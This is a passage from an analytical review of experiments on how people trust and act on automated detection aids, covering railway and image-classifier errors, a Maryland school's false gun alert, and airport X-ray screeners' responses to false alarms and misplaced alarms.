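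Even that gap came mostly from errors involving people close to the train. When the error was at least 40 metres away, the ratings differed by only one or two points, and neither difference was significant. Müller concludes that participants considered misses worse only when someone was in acute danger of being hit. This is reasonable, but everyone at risk in this comparison was outside the train's path, so "acute danger" has to include standing close to the path.

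Earlier detection experiments had often found false alarms more harmful than misses. Müller suggests that her results may differ because the errors in her study were easy to notice, or because false alarms seem less dangerous on a railway. She cites a 2006 study led by Madhavan in which easy misses and easy false alarms had similar effects on trust. Müller's participants also only rated the AI's output and did not have to act on it, so they avoided the extra effort a false alarm causes when it interrupts a pilot or sends a screener to open a bag.

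Müller's experiment did not include severe false alarms. Unnecessary braking may only delay a train, and Müller could not compare false alarms inside and outside the path. The experiment is good evidence that danger changes how people judge misses, but we cannot tell from it whether they would judge a dangerous false alarm just as harshly.

In the third experiment, adding a false alarm to a miss lowered the average rating from 71.5 to 65.1. In the second experiment, a false alarm alone had lowered the rating by about 16 points compared with perfect detection, so the two errors together had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. The published averages suggest that the added false alarm mattered little when the missed person was in the train's path and less than 80 metres away. In those cases it lowered the rating by at most three points, compared with about six to ten when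 the missed person was outside the path.

A screener's trust depends on whether an error affects how they respond to later advice. Müller found no evidence that the AI's errors in some sequences changed how participants rated other sequences. They gave error-free sequences about 95 points in all three experiments, whatever errors they saw elsewhere. There may have been a small effect on plausible misses, which received 65.3 points in the second experiment and 71.5 in the third, where the other faulty sequences were worse. A simple t-test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.025 for this difference, but I would not put much weight on one unplanned comparison.

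Based on this study, screeners would probably judge a dangerous miss more harshly than a harmless one, even if the aid could not tell the two apart. The study did not test whether they would then rely less on the aid when it raises no alarm, because Müller's participants made no decisions with the AI's help.

### One severe or mild false alarm

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) varied the severity of false alarms and did not include misses. They analysed the answers of 364 participants recruited through Prolific. Some imagined being military operators looking for security risks, and others imagined moderating social media for teenagers. Each person saw 14 images with the AI's classification, said whether they agreed and then learned the correct answer.

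The AI made at most one error, flagging something harmless as dangerous. Depending on the group, this happened on the first image, on the last, at a random point or never. To decide which errors were severe, the researchers had 117 other people label 30 candidate errors as "highly severe" or "not severe". They counted an error as severe if more people chose "highly severe" than "not severe", and set aside errors with a nearly even split as neutral.

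After the last image, participants answered 12 questions about trust on a five-point scale. The groups averaged as follows.

| | Error on first image | Error at random point | Error on last image | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Mild | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

The two groups in the last column saw no error, so the difference between them roughly indicates how much groups vary by chance. Mild errors hardly reduced trust. This counts against the view that any noticeable error lowers trust by about the same amount, a view Freel and colleagues trace to earlier work by van Waveren and others.

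Trust averaged about 2.92 among people who saw a severe error and 3.27 among those who saw a mild one. If the groups were equal in size, the gap of 0.35 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 points and is a little over half a standard deviation. Both groups saw one error in 14 images, so the frequency of errors can't explain the gap.

The published test of severity is much weaker (p = 0.039), probably because of how the software coded the groups. The baseline term in the analysis is far too small for the whole sample and about the size that a single group of 23 people would produce, so the test seems to compare severe with mild errors in only one of the two contexts and at one point in the sequence. The researchers also report an effect size of 0.04 for severity, but their figures imply about 0.01.

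The evidence that order matters is less firm. Trust was lowest when a severe error came last, which Freel and colleagues attribute to recency bias, the tendency to give recent events too much weight. But it was only 0.26 points lower than when the severe error came first, a difference of about 1.9 standard errors, and they do not list this comparison as significant. The interaction between severity and timing had a p-value of 0.005 with the error-free groups included and 0.08 without them. Earlier studies of robots also conflict. Luebbers and colleagues found in 2024 that late failures hurt trust more, whereas Rossi and colleagues found in 2017 that severe errors did more damage early.

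It is also unclear whether the military setting made people harsher. Trust in that setting was 0.91 points lower after a severe error on the last image than after a mild one (p < 0.0001), while no comparison in the social media setting was significant. That does not alone establish a difference between the settings, and the test of whether severity and timing had different effects in the two settings was not significant (p = 0.58).

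Some of the severity effect may come from the materials. The severe and mild errors involved different pictures, and the 117 raters judged how serious each error was but not how foolish it looked. Participants may also have relied on the researchers' description of how severe an error was, since the feedback in a sample survey item called the mistake "a very minor misclassification".

The questionnaire comes closer than Müller's scale to measuring willingness to rely on an AI, because it included statements about whether people could always rely on the classifier and depend on it completely. But three of its 12 statements were about risk, caution and negative consequences. Someone could score lower after a severe error only because they now saw more danger in using the AI, even if they expected it to be right as often as before. One participant wrote that it "'only' made one mistake, but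 it was a really big one".

Freel and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed with the AI on every image but report only the trust ratings. Those answers could have shown whether people who saw a severe error first became less willing to accept the next 13 classifications. People who saw the error last had no later images to judge. Screeners inspect many more bags after an error, so the groups that saw the error first are the better comparison. In those groups, trust was 0.26 points lower after a severe error than after a mild one, even though the AI had been right 13 times in a row since.

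### A false alarm that brought armed police

In October 2025, a false alarm at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, led police to draw guns on a student holding a bag of chips. The school district uses Omnilert, software that searches footage from existing security cameras for objects resembling guns. The 16-year-old told WMAR, a local television station, that officers made him kneel and handcuffed him (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*).

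Police responded to the alert even though staff had already corrected the error. According to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and safety officials reviewed and cancelled it within two minutes. At 7:17 the principal reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23.

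According to Maryland's Inspector General for Education, quoted in The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, the principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image, and noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police. Investigators found that zooming in on a phone could lead a user to overlook the cancellation message. They also found that the student's hand position, not the bag alone, had triggered the alert.

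The harm thus depended heavily on what people did after the alert. If the cancellation had reached the principal in time, the same software error would have taken two minutes of a few officials' time. An experimenter could vary the severity of false alarms in the same way, by keeping the image and the AI's mistake identical and changing only the consequence. This would avoid the differences between images that complicate both the railway and the classification experiments.

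The principal did not respond as we would expect from a cry-wolf effect. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports the inspector general's finding that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the district over two years required police notification. Matthews notes that not all the others were mistakes about guns, since some involved replicas or objects that deserved a closer look. Still, if 1% of alerts call for police, reporting every alert is worthwhile only if failing to report a real threat is more than 99 times as bad as a needless police response. A principal who pictures a brief visit by an officer could easily think it is, but might not if the police may point guns at teenagers.

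Misses by such software can be far worse. Matthews also describes a lawsuit over a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025. An injured student alleges that Omnilert failed to detect the attacker's handgun, though no court has established this. Four students from the Maryland incident sued the company, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026.

At an airport, too, rare but severe false alarms can make the average false alarm considerably worse. The disruption at Cologne/Bonn equalled about 24,000 needless searches of five minutes each. If one false alarm in 10,000 (an assumed rate) caused a disruption of that size, the average false alarm would be as bad as 3.4 ordinary needless searches. A miss that is 50 times as bad as an ordinary needless search would then be only about 15 times as bad as the average false alarm. In the earlier example, where 27% of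 alarms are correct, a screener who cannot see the image should still search every bag that raises an alarm.

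## Professional screeners working with explosives detection

In experiments with realistic X-ray images, certified airport screeners dismissed around half of an aid's correct alarms when the explosives were hard to recognise. In one experiment, they also cleared most of the bombs for which the aid gave no alarm. They did this even though they know from their work what a missed weapon would mean, while students in a laboratory have to imagine it or learn it from a points scheme. None of these experiments varied the severity of an error, but they suggest that frequent false alarms can lead trained people to miss bombs, even if each false alarm does little harm by itself.

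### Three detectors with different errors

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport screeners on simulated images of cabin bags. Some bags contained a gun, a knife or explosives, and some of the explosives were much harder to recognise than others. The researchers compared three simulated explosives detectors, all with on-screen alarm resolution.

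CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter with an article by Hügli, explains the choice of aids. The standard aid resembled the detectors then used at checkpoints. The low-alarm aid detected somewhat less but had a much lower false alarm rate. The part-time aid simulated an airport using the standard detector on only a quarter of its bags, selected by passenger and flight risk.

| | Standard aid | Low-alarm aid | Part-time aid |
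|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Accuracy | 81% | 92% | 88% |
| PPV | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Screeners' compliance | 28% | 48% | 32% |

The sensitivity and accuracy figures are calculated from the published rates. The accuracy figures assume that about 9% of the images contained explosives, which is roughly what the PPVs imply.

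Screeners complied about equally often with the standard and part-time aids, which both had a positive predictive value (PPV, the share of alarms that are correct) of 0.3. They complied much more often with the low-alarm aid, which had a PPV of 0.5. Sensitivity predicted compliance poorly, since the low-alarm aid was no better than the standard aid at telling explosives from harmless items. The number of false alarms was also a poor predictor, since the standard aid raised four times as many as the part-time aid but had similar compliance.

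Compliance rose with accuracy across the three aids, but not in proportion. Going from 81% to 88% accuracy raised compliance by four percentage points, and going from 88% to 92% raised it by 16. Accuracy is a poor guide to compliance because it mostly counts the times an aid was right not to raise an alarm. These made up about 98% of the part-time aid's correct results, and a screener can learn very little from them about whether a given alarm is real.

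However, some of the close match between compliance and PPV would occur even if screeners never looked at the red frames. For example, a screener might find 70% of explosives without help and wrongly report 5% of harmless bags (assumed figures). This person would call about 25% of alarmed bags dangerous at a PPV of 0.3 and 38% at a PPV of 0.5, because more of the alarmed bags hold explosives at the higher PPV. If a screener judged every alarm perfectly, compliance would equal the PPV exactly.

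The correct alarms that screeners dismissed are better evidence for a cry-wolf effect. With the standard aid, screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms on difficult explosives, so they found far fewer of these explosives than the 86% the aid could have found alone. CASRA reports that this problem was worst with the standard aid. Screeners complied more often with correct alarms than with false ones, but they could not reliably tell the two apart on difficult targets.

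Screeners had much less trouble with the explosives that were easy to recognise. They found between 79% and 88% of these with each of the three aids, and were more confident about them. The part-time aid alarmed on only 21% of explosives, so even if its users followed every correct alarm, they must have found at least 73% of the explosives it missed. The standard and low-alarm aids helped most with the difficult explosives, where screeners were least able to check whether an alarm was right.

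### Correct alarms ignored, unmarked bombs missed

Huegli and colleagues, the same team with the name spelled differently, tested 100 screeners from one international airport in 2022 and analysed the results of 98. They randomly assigned each screener to one of three groups. One group judged fairly easy images without an aid, another judged easy images with an aid, and the third judged more cluttered images with an aid. The bombs were hard to recognise even in the easy images.

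Each screener saw 384 images, of which 16 contained a bomb, 16 a gun and 16 a knife. The explosives detector alarmed on 12 of the 16 bombs and on 34 harmless images, so about 26% of its alarms were correct. The researchers told screeners the detector's hit rate and false alarm rate beforehand. They gave feedback on 56 practice images but not during the test.

| | Easy images | Difficult images |
|---|---|---|
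| Compliance with correct alarms | 58% | 46% |
| Compliance with false alarms | 13% | 8% |
| Reliance on silence when there was a bomb | 60% | 82% |
| Reliance on silence when the bag was harmless | 91% | 97% |
| Bombs found by screener and aid together | 54% | 39% |

The last row follows from the others. The aid would have found 75% of the bombs if screeners had sent every bag it flagged to a search. Screeners with the aid found more bombs than the unaided group on the easy images, but not on the difficult ones.

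Ignoring a correct alarm and missing a bomb that the aid also missed both mean clearing a dangerous bag, although the first seems to show too little trust in the aid and the second too much. On the difficult images, screeners complied less when the aid raised an alarm and relied on it more when it didn't. This points to less caution about bags in general rather than less trust in the aid.

The group averages for alarmed images support this reading, since they imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.3 in both versions. The clutter apparently did little to weaken screeners' ability to tell correct alarms from false ones, and mainly made them more reluctant to call a bag dangerous. This is a rough calculation, and the difference in compliance with false alarms was not significant. Huegli and colleagues put more weight on recognition. They argue that on difficult images screeners could not see which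 alarms were correct but still met many false ones, so they began to disregard the alarms.

By the benchmark, dismissing alarms was the more serious mistake. About 15% of the alarmed bags that screeners cleared in the easy version contained a bomb, as did 17% in the difficult version. Screeners' own inspection had lowered the chance of a bomb from 26%, but it was still far above the 2% below which clearing a bag makes sense at a cost ratio of 50.

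Clearing images without an alarm is easier to defend, because only about 1% of those that screeners cleared contained a bomb. The researchers call this high reliance on the aid seemingly rational. The average screener missed about 7.4 of the 16 bombs in the easy version and 9.8 in the difficult one. In both versions, the aid had correctly marked about two thirds of the missed bombs.

If false alarms caused those dismissals, the less serious type of error led to most of the more serious errors. The 2022 experiment alone can't show that they did, because every aided group worked with the same false alarm rate. A screener who sees nothing suspicious inside a red frame might clear the bag even if the aid rarely raised false alarms. The 2020 comparison of aids makes it more likely that false alarms contributed, but some of the dismissals would surely have happened anyway.

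The evidence for over-reliance is open to a similar doubt. Huegli and colleagues conclude that screeners missed most of the four bombs the aid failed to flag because they relied too heavily on the lack of an alarm. But their analysis of reliance covers only screeners who had an aid, so it does not show how many of those bombs screeners would have missed without one. The unaided group found fewer bombs overall, which suggests that many were hard to see.

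A later experiment also suggests that detection depends on how hard the bombs are to recognise. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, again used an aid that missed a quarter of the bombs, but these bombs were easier for trained people to recognise. Screeners found 90–93% of them. Even if they had followed every correct alarm, they must have found at least 60–72% of the bombs that the aid missed, compared with 40% and 18% in the two versions of the 2022 task. The researchers had excluded seven screeners with unusually low detection rates, which raises the figures slightly, but professionals evidently keep looking when the aid gives no alarm.

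In the 2022 experiment, screeners' stated trust in the aid had no significant correlation with their compliance or reliance, whether or not the bag was dangerous. With 59 people, a correlation needed to reach about 0.26 to be significant, so the experiment could have missed a modest link. The largest correlations were −0.22 for compliance and 0.20 for reliance, both on images with a bomb, so screeners who said they trusted the aid more were, if anything, slightly less likely to act on its correct alarms.

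### What training changed

Professionals might use an aid differently from students because they understand the stakes, or only because they read X-ray images better. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, compared 30 certified screeners with 31 students and later excluded one student for poor performance. Half of each group had an aid.

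Participants looked for guns and knives, which appeared in half of the images. The aid never missed a target outright, but on a quarter of the images it either raised a false alarm or marked the wrong place. Its users could switch at any time between no help, a frame around the whole bag and a frame around the suspected object. Three of the 15 professionals with an aid chose no help throughout.

| | Screeners without aid | Screeners with aid | Students without aid | Students with aid |
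|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.29 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| Threshold for reporting a target (c) | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Targets correctly located | 74% | 78% | 42% | 57% |
| Compliance | – | 76% | – | 58% |
| Reliance | – | 96% | – | 88% |
| Trust rating (1 to 7) | – | 4.3 | – | 4.0 |

Chavaillaz and colleagues conclude that the aid improved the students' performance but not the professionals'. The difference in benefit between the two groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.060). Students with the aid still performed far worse than professionals without it.

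The conclusion about professionals depends on using d′ as the measure of performance. Both groups were more willing to report a target when they had an aid. Under the normal model, the professionals' averages imply that their hit rate rose from about 76% to 84% and their false alarm rate from about 6% to 9%. If a miss is much worse than a needless search, that is an improvement even though d′ barely changed. But the share of targets they located correctly rose by only four percentage points, which was not significant, so some of the extra hits may have come from marking the wrong object in a dangerous bag.

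Professionals complied with the aid and relied on it more than students did. The researchers had expected the opposite, and suggest that experience helps professionals judge how reliable an aid is. The professionals' compliance rate of 76% was close to the 75% of images on which the aid was right, and their reliance rate of 96% was close to the aid's 100% accuracy when it raised no alarm.

Skill alone could produce the same pattern. If the two kinds of error were equally common, 80% of the bags with an alarm contained a target, so people who were better at finding targets would agree with the alarms more often. At the detection rates of the unaided groups, a professional who ignored the aid would have called about 62% of the alarmed bags dangerous, and a student about 41%. This 21-point gap is slightly larger than the 18-point gap the researchers observed. Training clearly changed what people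 could see in the images, but these results are weak evidence that it changed how much they deferred to the aid.

It is also unclear whether training changed the role of trust. Students who rated the aid more highly complied with it more (r = 0.56), while the professionals' ratings were unrelated to their compliance (r = −0.06). However, the analysis included only 12 professionals, after excluding the three who refused help, so the true correlation for professionals could be quite large. The professionals were also nearly 20 years older than the students on average, so training was not the only difference between the groups.

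Because this aid always alarmed when a bag contained a target, the experiment can't show how professionals respond to the absence of an alarm after the aid has missed a target. In the 2025 experiment, where the aid missed a quarter of the bombs, screeners rated their trust at only about 3 on the same scale. The researchers think the screeners based their ratings on how well the aid found bombs. That is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in their targets, images and participants.

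Job experience seems to affect how much an aid helps screeners. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments with screeners at two international airports. The aid helped experienced screeners only with explosives that were hard to recognise, whereas it also helped screeners with less than a year of service with easier ones. But the two airports' screeners also differed in how familiar they were with such aids.

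### Sending every alarmed bag to a search

The 2018 experiments also compared on-screen alarm resolution with an automated decision. The automated decision led to the best detection of explosives, but with a slightly higher false alarm rate. Schwaninger and his co-authors have since argued repeatedly for automated decisions. They would also accept a clear instruction to screeners to send every bag that triggers an alarm to a search, which has the same effect if screeners follow it. According to CASRA, airports in most countries already use an automated decision with explosives detectors.

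The argument against asking the screener for a second opinion is that too many bombs get through. Applying the screeners' behaviour in 2022 to the earlier example of 1,000 bags, 42 of them with explosives, gives a rough estimate of the harm. It is measured in needless searches, with one missed bomb counted as 50.

| Policy | Needless searches | Bombs missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search alarmed bags, clear the rest unseen | 86 | 10.5 | 611 |
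| Screener decides on every bag, easy images | 90 | 19.5 | 1,066 |
| Screener decides on every bag, difficult images | 33 | 25.6 | 1,314 |
| Search alarmed bags, screener judges the rest, easy images | 165 | 6.3 | 480 |
| Search alarmed bags, screener judges the rest, difficult images | 112 | 8.6 | 543 |

On easy images, screeners who decided for themselves caused about as many needless searches as they would have by always following the aid, but missed almost twice as many bombs. They cleared most of the harmless bags that the aid flagged, and about 78 of their 90 needless searches were of bags it had not flagged. Some of those searches were probably for suspected guns and knives, which the table leaves out, so not all of them were wasted.

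Searching every alarmed bag adds 75 to 79 needless searches per 1,000 bags and catches 13 to 17 more bombs. At this prevalence, the change is worthwhile if a miss is more than about six times as bad as a needless search. If only one bag in 10,000 held a bomb and screeners behaved the same way, a miss would have to be about 2,000 to 2,500 times as bad. Most people would probably accept that ratio for a bomb on an aircraft, but it is much less clear that they would for a pocketknife.

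The 2020 experiment suggests that an airport could do better with a detector that finds fewer explosives. The standard aid caught 86% of them, but screeners dismissed about half of its correct alarms on difficult targets. Even if screeners had found every difficult target the aid missed, they would have detected only about 57% of these targets. The low-alarm aid would have found 60% if it had made the decisions without screeners, with a quarter as many false alarms. The gap is too small to take literally, since "about half" is approximate, but a detector's hit rate is evidently a poor guide to how many explosives a checkpoint will stop.

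The delay and extra work caused by automated decisions depend mostly on the false alarm rate. At 20%, about 200 of every 1,000 harmless bags go to a search. If each search takes five minutes, as guessed earlier, passengers lose nearly 17 hours for every 1,000 bags. CASRA calls this impractical but considers searches of 5% of bags feasible without additional staff. On-screen resolution avoids much of the delay, because screeners cleared 87–92% of the false alarms in the 2022 experiment. In 2020, screeners using the standard aid cleared so many of its false alarms that they sent about as many harmless bags to a search as users of the other two aids.

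The 5% figure comes from a computer simulation that Sterchi and Schwaninger published in 2015. As CASRA's *Science & Security March 2018* (2018) explains, they simulated 192 combinations of screener experience, false alarm rate and time needed to test a bag for traces of explosive, running each for 200 one-hour sessions. They could not simply multiply the number of searches by their length, because a trace test might slow the line only if it occupies an officer who would otherwise be opening bags and this eventually creates a backlog. Extra alarms may therefore cause almost no delay at an airport with spare capacity at the search table but slow the line at a busy one.

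CASRA recommends removing the screener's discretion whenever the PPV is below 0.5. The benchmark results don't specifically support that limit. It would be the right cut-off for someone who could not see the image and considered a miss exactly as bad as a needless search, but no one at an airport considers them equally bad. The limit makes more sense as a rough guide to when screeners start ignoring too many correct alarms. The rule would cover nearly every detector because explosives, including simulated ones, appear in only about 1–2% of bags at checkpoints. At 1.5%, a detector with a hit rate of 80% would need a false alarm rate of about 1.2% to reach a PPV of 0.5.

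An automated decision does not help detect bombs that raise no alarm, so the researchers want screeners to keep inspecting every image for explosives as well as for guns and knives. They also assume that a search will find the bomb, but their experiments ended when the screener chose to search or clear the bag. An officer who has opened hundreds of harmless bags after false alarms might also grow careless, in which case the automated decision would shift some of the cry-wolf effect from X-ray screening to the bag search.

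### From the simulator to the checkpoint

All of these studies used simulated tasks, without the fear of a real attack or the pressure of a queue. The alarms were also placed artificially. In the 2020s experiments with a single type of detector, X-ray specialists drew the red frames by hand to produce the intended error rates. A real detector might raise false alarms over objects that look more like explosives, which screeners would find harder to dismiss, or over objects that look less like them, which would be easier.

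The 2022 and 2025 experiments each used screeners from one airport, and the 2018 study used screeners from two. Countries train and certify screeners differently, and some airports may already tell their staff to search after every alarm. Schwaninger co-authored all five studies, so their agreement supports the automated decision less strongly than agreement among independent teams would.

The prevalence of threats probably matters most. Explosives appeared in about 9% of the images in 2020, 4% in 2022 and 12% in 2025, all well above the 1–2% at checkpoints. Screeners may overlook even more of the bombs the system doesn't flag at work than they did in the simulator, because rare threats are easier to miss.

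When explosives are rare, each alarm is also less likely to be correct. At a prevalence of 1.5%, the standard aid from 2020 would have a PPV of about 6% instead of 30%. If compliance falls with the PPV, screeners would dismiss correct alarms more often than they did in the experiment. CT scanners may reduce the problem, since researchers expect CT-based detectors to have false alarm rates below 5%. But with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the PPV at this prevalence would be only about 20%, lower than that of the aid whose correct alarms screeners ignored half the time.

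## Alarms that point to the wrong place

On-screen alarm resolution has another weakness when the aid produces a miscue, such as a frame around a laptop charger in a bag that also holds a knife. A miscue is hard to classify as a false alarm or a miss, because the alarm is wrong about the charger but the bag does deserve a search. A screener who wrongly believes the alarm sends the bag to an officer, who may find the knife, while one who correctly dismisses it will catch the knife only by continuing to look. Under an automated decision, the bag is searched whatever the screener believes, so the harm from a miscue depends largely on the procedure that follows it.

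### Misplaced alarms in bags with guns and knives

Huegli and colleagues tested the effect of miscues in their 2025 experiment with 112 professional screeners, and analyzed data from 99 of them. After 66 practice images with feedback, each screener judged 534 images without feedback. Explosives appeared in 64 of these, guns in 32 and knives in 32, and no bag contained more than one threat.

The aid looked only for explosives. It marked 48 of the 64 images that contained them (75%) and raised 32 wrong alarms on the other 470 images (7%). The three groups of screeners differed only in where those wrong alarms appeared.

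| | Ordinary false alarms | Miscues only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms on explosives | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Wrong alarms on harmless bags | 32 | 0 | 16 |
| Wrong alarms on bags with a gun or knife | 0 | 32 | 16 |
| Alarmed bags that held any threat | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Bags without an alarm that held a gun or knife | 14% | 7% | 11% |
| Explosives found by screener and aid together | 93% | 92% | 90% |
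| Trust rating (1 to 7) | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Screeners in both groups with miscues found fewer knives than those who saw only ordinary false alarms (p = 0.04 for miscues only and p = 0.02 for the mixture). The difference was about 8 percentage points. Miscues had less effect on the detection of guns, which are larger and vary less in shape. The miscue-only group found about as many guns as the group with ordinary false alarms, while the mixed group found significantly fewer. Detection of explosives did not differ significantly between the groups.

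The 8-point drop probably understates the effect of a single miscue. In the miscue-only group, only 16 of the 32 knives had a misplaced frame in the same image. If miscues affected only those images, detection there must have dropped by about 16 points. In the mixed group, only eight knives had a misplaced frame in the same image, yet overall detection fell by about as much as in the miscue-only group. That would mean either a drop of about 32 points on those eight knives or a more general loss of attention.

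But miscues would be much rarer at a checkpoint. If a detector with a 7% false alarm rate is equally likely to give a false alarm whether or not a bag holds a knife, about 7% of bags with knives will have a frame in the wrong place. Losing 16 to 32 points on those bags would lower overall knife detection by only one or two points. For an older detector with a 20% false alarm rate, the loss would be three to six points. Huegli and colleagues expect miscues to do more harm at checkpoints than in their experiment, because threats are rarer there, so these estimates could be too low.

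### Dismissing the alarm and missing the knife

Screeners in all three groups complied about equally with correct alarms, but those in the miscue-only group complied least with wrong alarms. Huegli and colleagues take this as evidence that screeners recognised many miscues and adapted to them instead of following the aid blindly.

Their measure of compliance makes this less certain. Screeners counted as complying only if they called the bag dangerous and marked the framed object. A screener who ignored the frame and marked the knife instead therefore counted as not complying, although the bag would have been searched. This could not happen in the group with ordinary false alarms, because the bags with wrong alarms contained no real threat. Non-compliance with miscues thus includes both the best response, finding the knife, and the worst, clearing the bag.

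The measure of detection was similarly strict. If a screener marked the harmless framed object in a bag with a knife, the researchers scored the knife as missed. Officers at a checkpoint would have searched that bag, so they might have found some of the missed knives. But an officer might instead have tested the framed object for traces of explosive, found none and returned the bag without looking for anything else.

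A screener who recognises that an alarm is wrong knows only that the marked object is not an explosive. They still have to search the rest of the image to find out whether the bag holds something else. Time pressure probably does not explain why screeners failed to do this, because they had 15 seconds for each bag but typically took only about 3.4 seconds when it contained explosives.

By the benchmark, screeners in the miscue-only group should have become far more suspicious of a bag after dismissing its alarm. Every bag with a wrong alarm in that group held a gun or knife, so a screener who had correctly ruled out an explosive could be certain that the bag held one of these weapons. In the mixed group, the chance was 50%. Among bags without an alarm, only 7% in the miscue-only group and 11% in the mixed group held a gun or knife.

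But screeners had little opportunity to learn this. The researchers told them that miscues could happen, but not how often. The practice images included only four guns and four knives, so screeners in the miscue-only group had presumably seen about four miscues before the feedback stopped. Huegli and colleagues suggest that these screeners nevertheless learned to look for another threat after a wrong alarm, and that this was harder in the mixed group, where a bag with a wrong alarm might contain no threat. The evidence for this is thin, because the two groups found knives about equally often and the difference for guns was not significant (p = 0.08).

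Trust ratings hardly differed between the groups (p = 0.84), even though a miscue can contribute to a missed weapon and an ordinary false alarm usually causes a delay of a few minutes. This may be because screeners learn little from a miscue. The aid was never supposed to find knives, so a screener who noticed the knife had no reason to blame the aid for more than a false alarm, and one who missed it did not know that anything had gone wrong. The ratings therefore don't show whether screeners would have trusted the aid as much if they had known the consequences of a miscue.

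### Do people stop searching too early?

Huegli and colleagues propose that a miscue leads screeners to end their search too soon, because after checking the framed area they may feel that they have checked the whole bag. Similarly, when an image contains two targets, people who have found one often miss the other, particularly if it looks different.

The experiment offers no direct evidence of early stopping. It did not include eye tracking, and response times did not differ significantly between the groups. Similar times do not rule out early stopping, because a screener who spends one second on the frame and finishes in the usual time has one second less for the rest of the image.

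Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan (2005) found a much larger effect in an earlier experiment. As Huegli and colleagues describe it, students looked for knives in greyscale X-ray images with an aid that marked a location. Correct marks helped them, especially when the aid was reliable, but they missed most of the knives when the aid marked the wrong place.

Training and colour images may both have protected the professional screeners. The two aids also gave different information. The students' aid was meant to detect knives, so a mark was a reason to expect the knife there and not elsewhere. A frame from an explosives detector gives no information about where a knife might be, and a screener who understands this should be less easily misled.

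*Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024) gives better evidence of early stopping, though with letters instead of bags. The analysis covered 163 people who looked for a T among rotated Ls on a background resembling breast tissue. A third of the displays contained a T. One of the three groups saw no marks. The other two saw a red circle on every display with a T and on half of those without one. When there was a T, the circle surrounded it 75% of the time for one group and 25% for the other.

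| | No marks | Mostly accurate marks | Mostly inaccurate marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, correct mark | – | 89% | 84% |
| Targets found, mark elsewhere | – | 42% | 62% |
| Targets found overall | 63% | 78% | 67% |
| Time to report no target, mark present | – | 3.3 s | 4.5 s |
| Time to report no target, no mark | 4.4 s | 3.5 s | 4.4 s |

Incorrect marks did harm only when the aid was usually accurate. People with the more accurate aid also stopped searching sooner on displays without a target, and sooner still when a mark was present. Each error by the more accurate aid was therefore more harmful, but its users still found more targets overall.

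Giving up sooner was partly sensible. Before participants looked at a display, the chance that it held a target was one in three. A participant who had ruled out the marked letter should have lowered that estimate to 20% if the marks were mostly accurate, and raised it to 43% if they were mostly inaccurate. (Moher and colleagues give 12.5% and 37.5%, but these are shares of all marked displays, including those where the mark was correct.) Participants estimated 23% and 37%, so they seem to have had a fair idea of the odds.

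The screeners don't have the same excuse. In both groups with miscues, a dismissed alarm meant that a gun or knife was more likely. At a real checkpoint, a dismissed alarm should leave the odds of a knife roughly unchanged, so the rest of the bag would deserve as thorough a search as any other. If screeners do stop early after an explosives alarm, they are either applying a habit that suits a different kind of aid or reacting to the red frame itself.

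Conspicuous objects can shorten a search even when they carry no information. In *Distractor avoidance and early quitting in visual search*, Shaikh, Mbithi and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 40 people looking for a vertical blue bar among tilted ones. A large red bar, which was never the target, appeared on half of the displays. Participants missed 6.5% of targets when it was present and 4.2% when it was absent. On displays without a target, they answered sooner and looked at about 6.5% less of the screen when the red bar was present.

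Participants mostly avoided looking at the red bar, so it did not cause misses by holding their gaze. When the bar was present, they more often ended the search before looking at the target, and more often looked straight at the target without reporting it. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that ignoring the bar took up mental resources. If red frames work the same way, telling screeners to look at the whole image would prevent only some of the misses.

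*Salient distractors influence information accrual rather than quitting threshold in visual search* (Becker, Moher and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a conspicuous object adds to the evidence that the target is absent, and disputes that it makes people settle for less evidence before they stop. In its model, a searcher gathers evidence until it reaches a limit for "present" or "absent". Each ordinary object that is not the target moves the total slightly towards "absent", and a conspicuous one moves it much further. The searcher then needs to examine less of the remaining display to reach the "absent" limit.

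The model predicts the opposite effect if the conspicuous object resembles the target, and Becker and colleagues found some support for this. When the large red bar was vertical, like the target, people took longer to report that no target was present. They also missed fewer targets in the first of two experiments, but not in the second. If the same holds for screeners, a frame around an obviously harmless object would be more likely to end the search than one around something that looks like a weapon. Nobody appears to have tested this with bags, and a screener may treat an official alarm differently from a red bar they know to be irrelevant.

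### Reducing the damage

Huegli and colleagues again recommend searching every alarmed bag. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025), in which Hügli and Schwaninger summarise the experiment, instead advises telling screeners to inspect the whole image after an alarm. This would take fewer resources than searching more bags, but the experiment did not test the instruction. In a study that Moher and colleagues describe, Kunar and Watson told people to ignore the marks. Wrong marks then caused fewer misses and false alarms, but people still relied on them too much.

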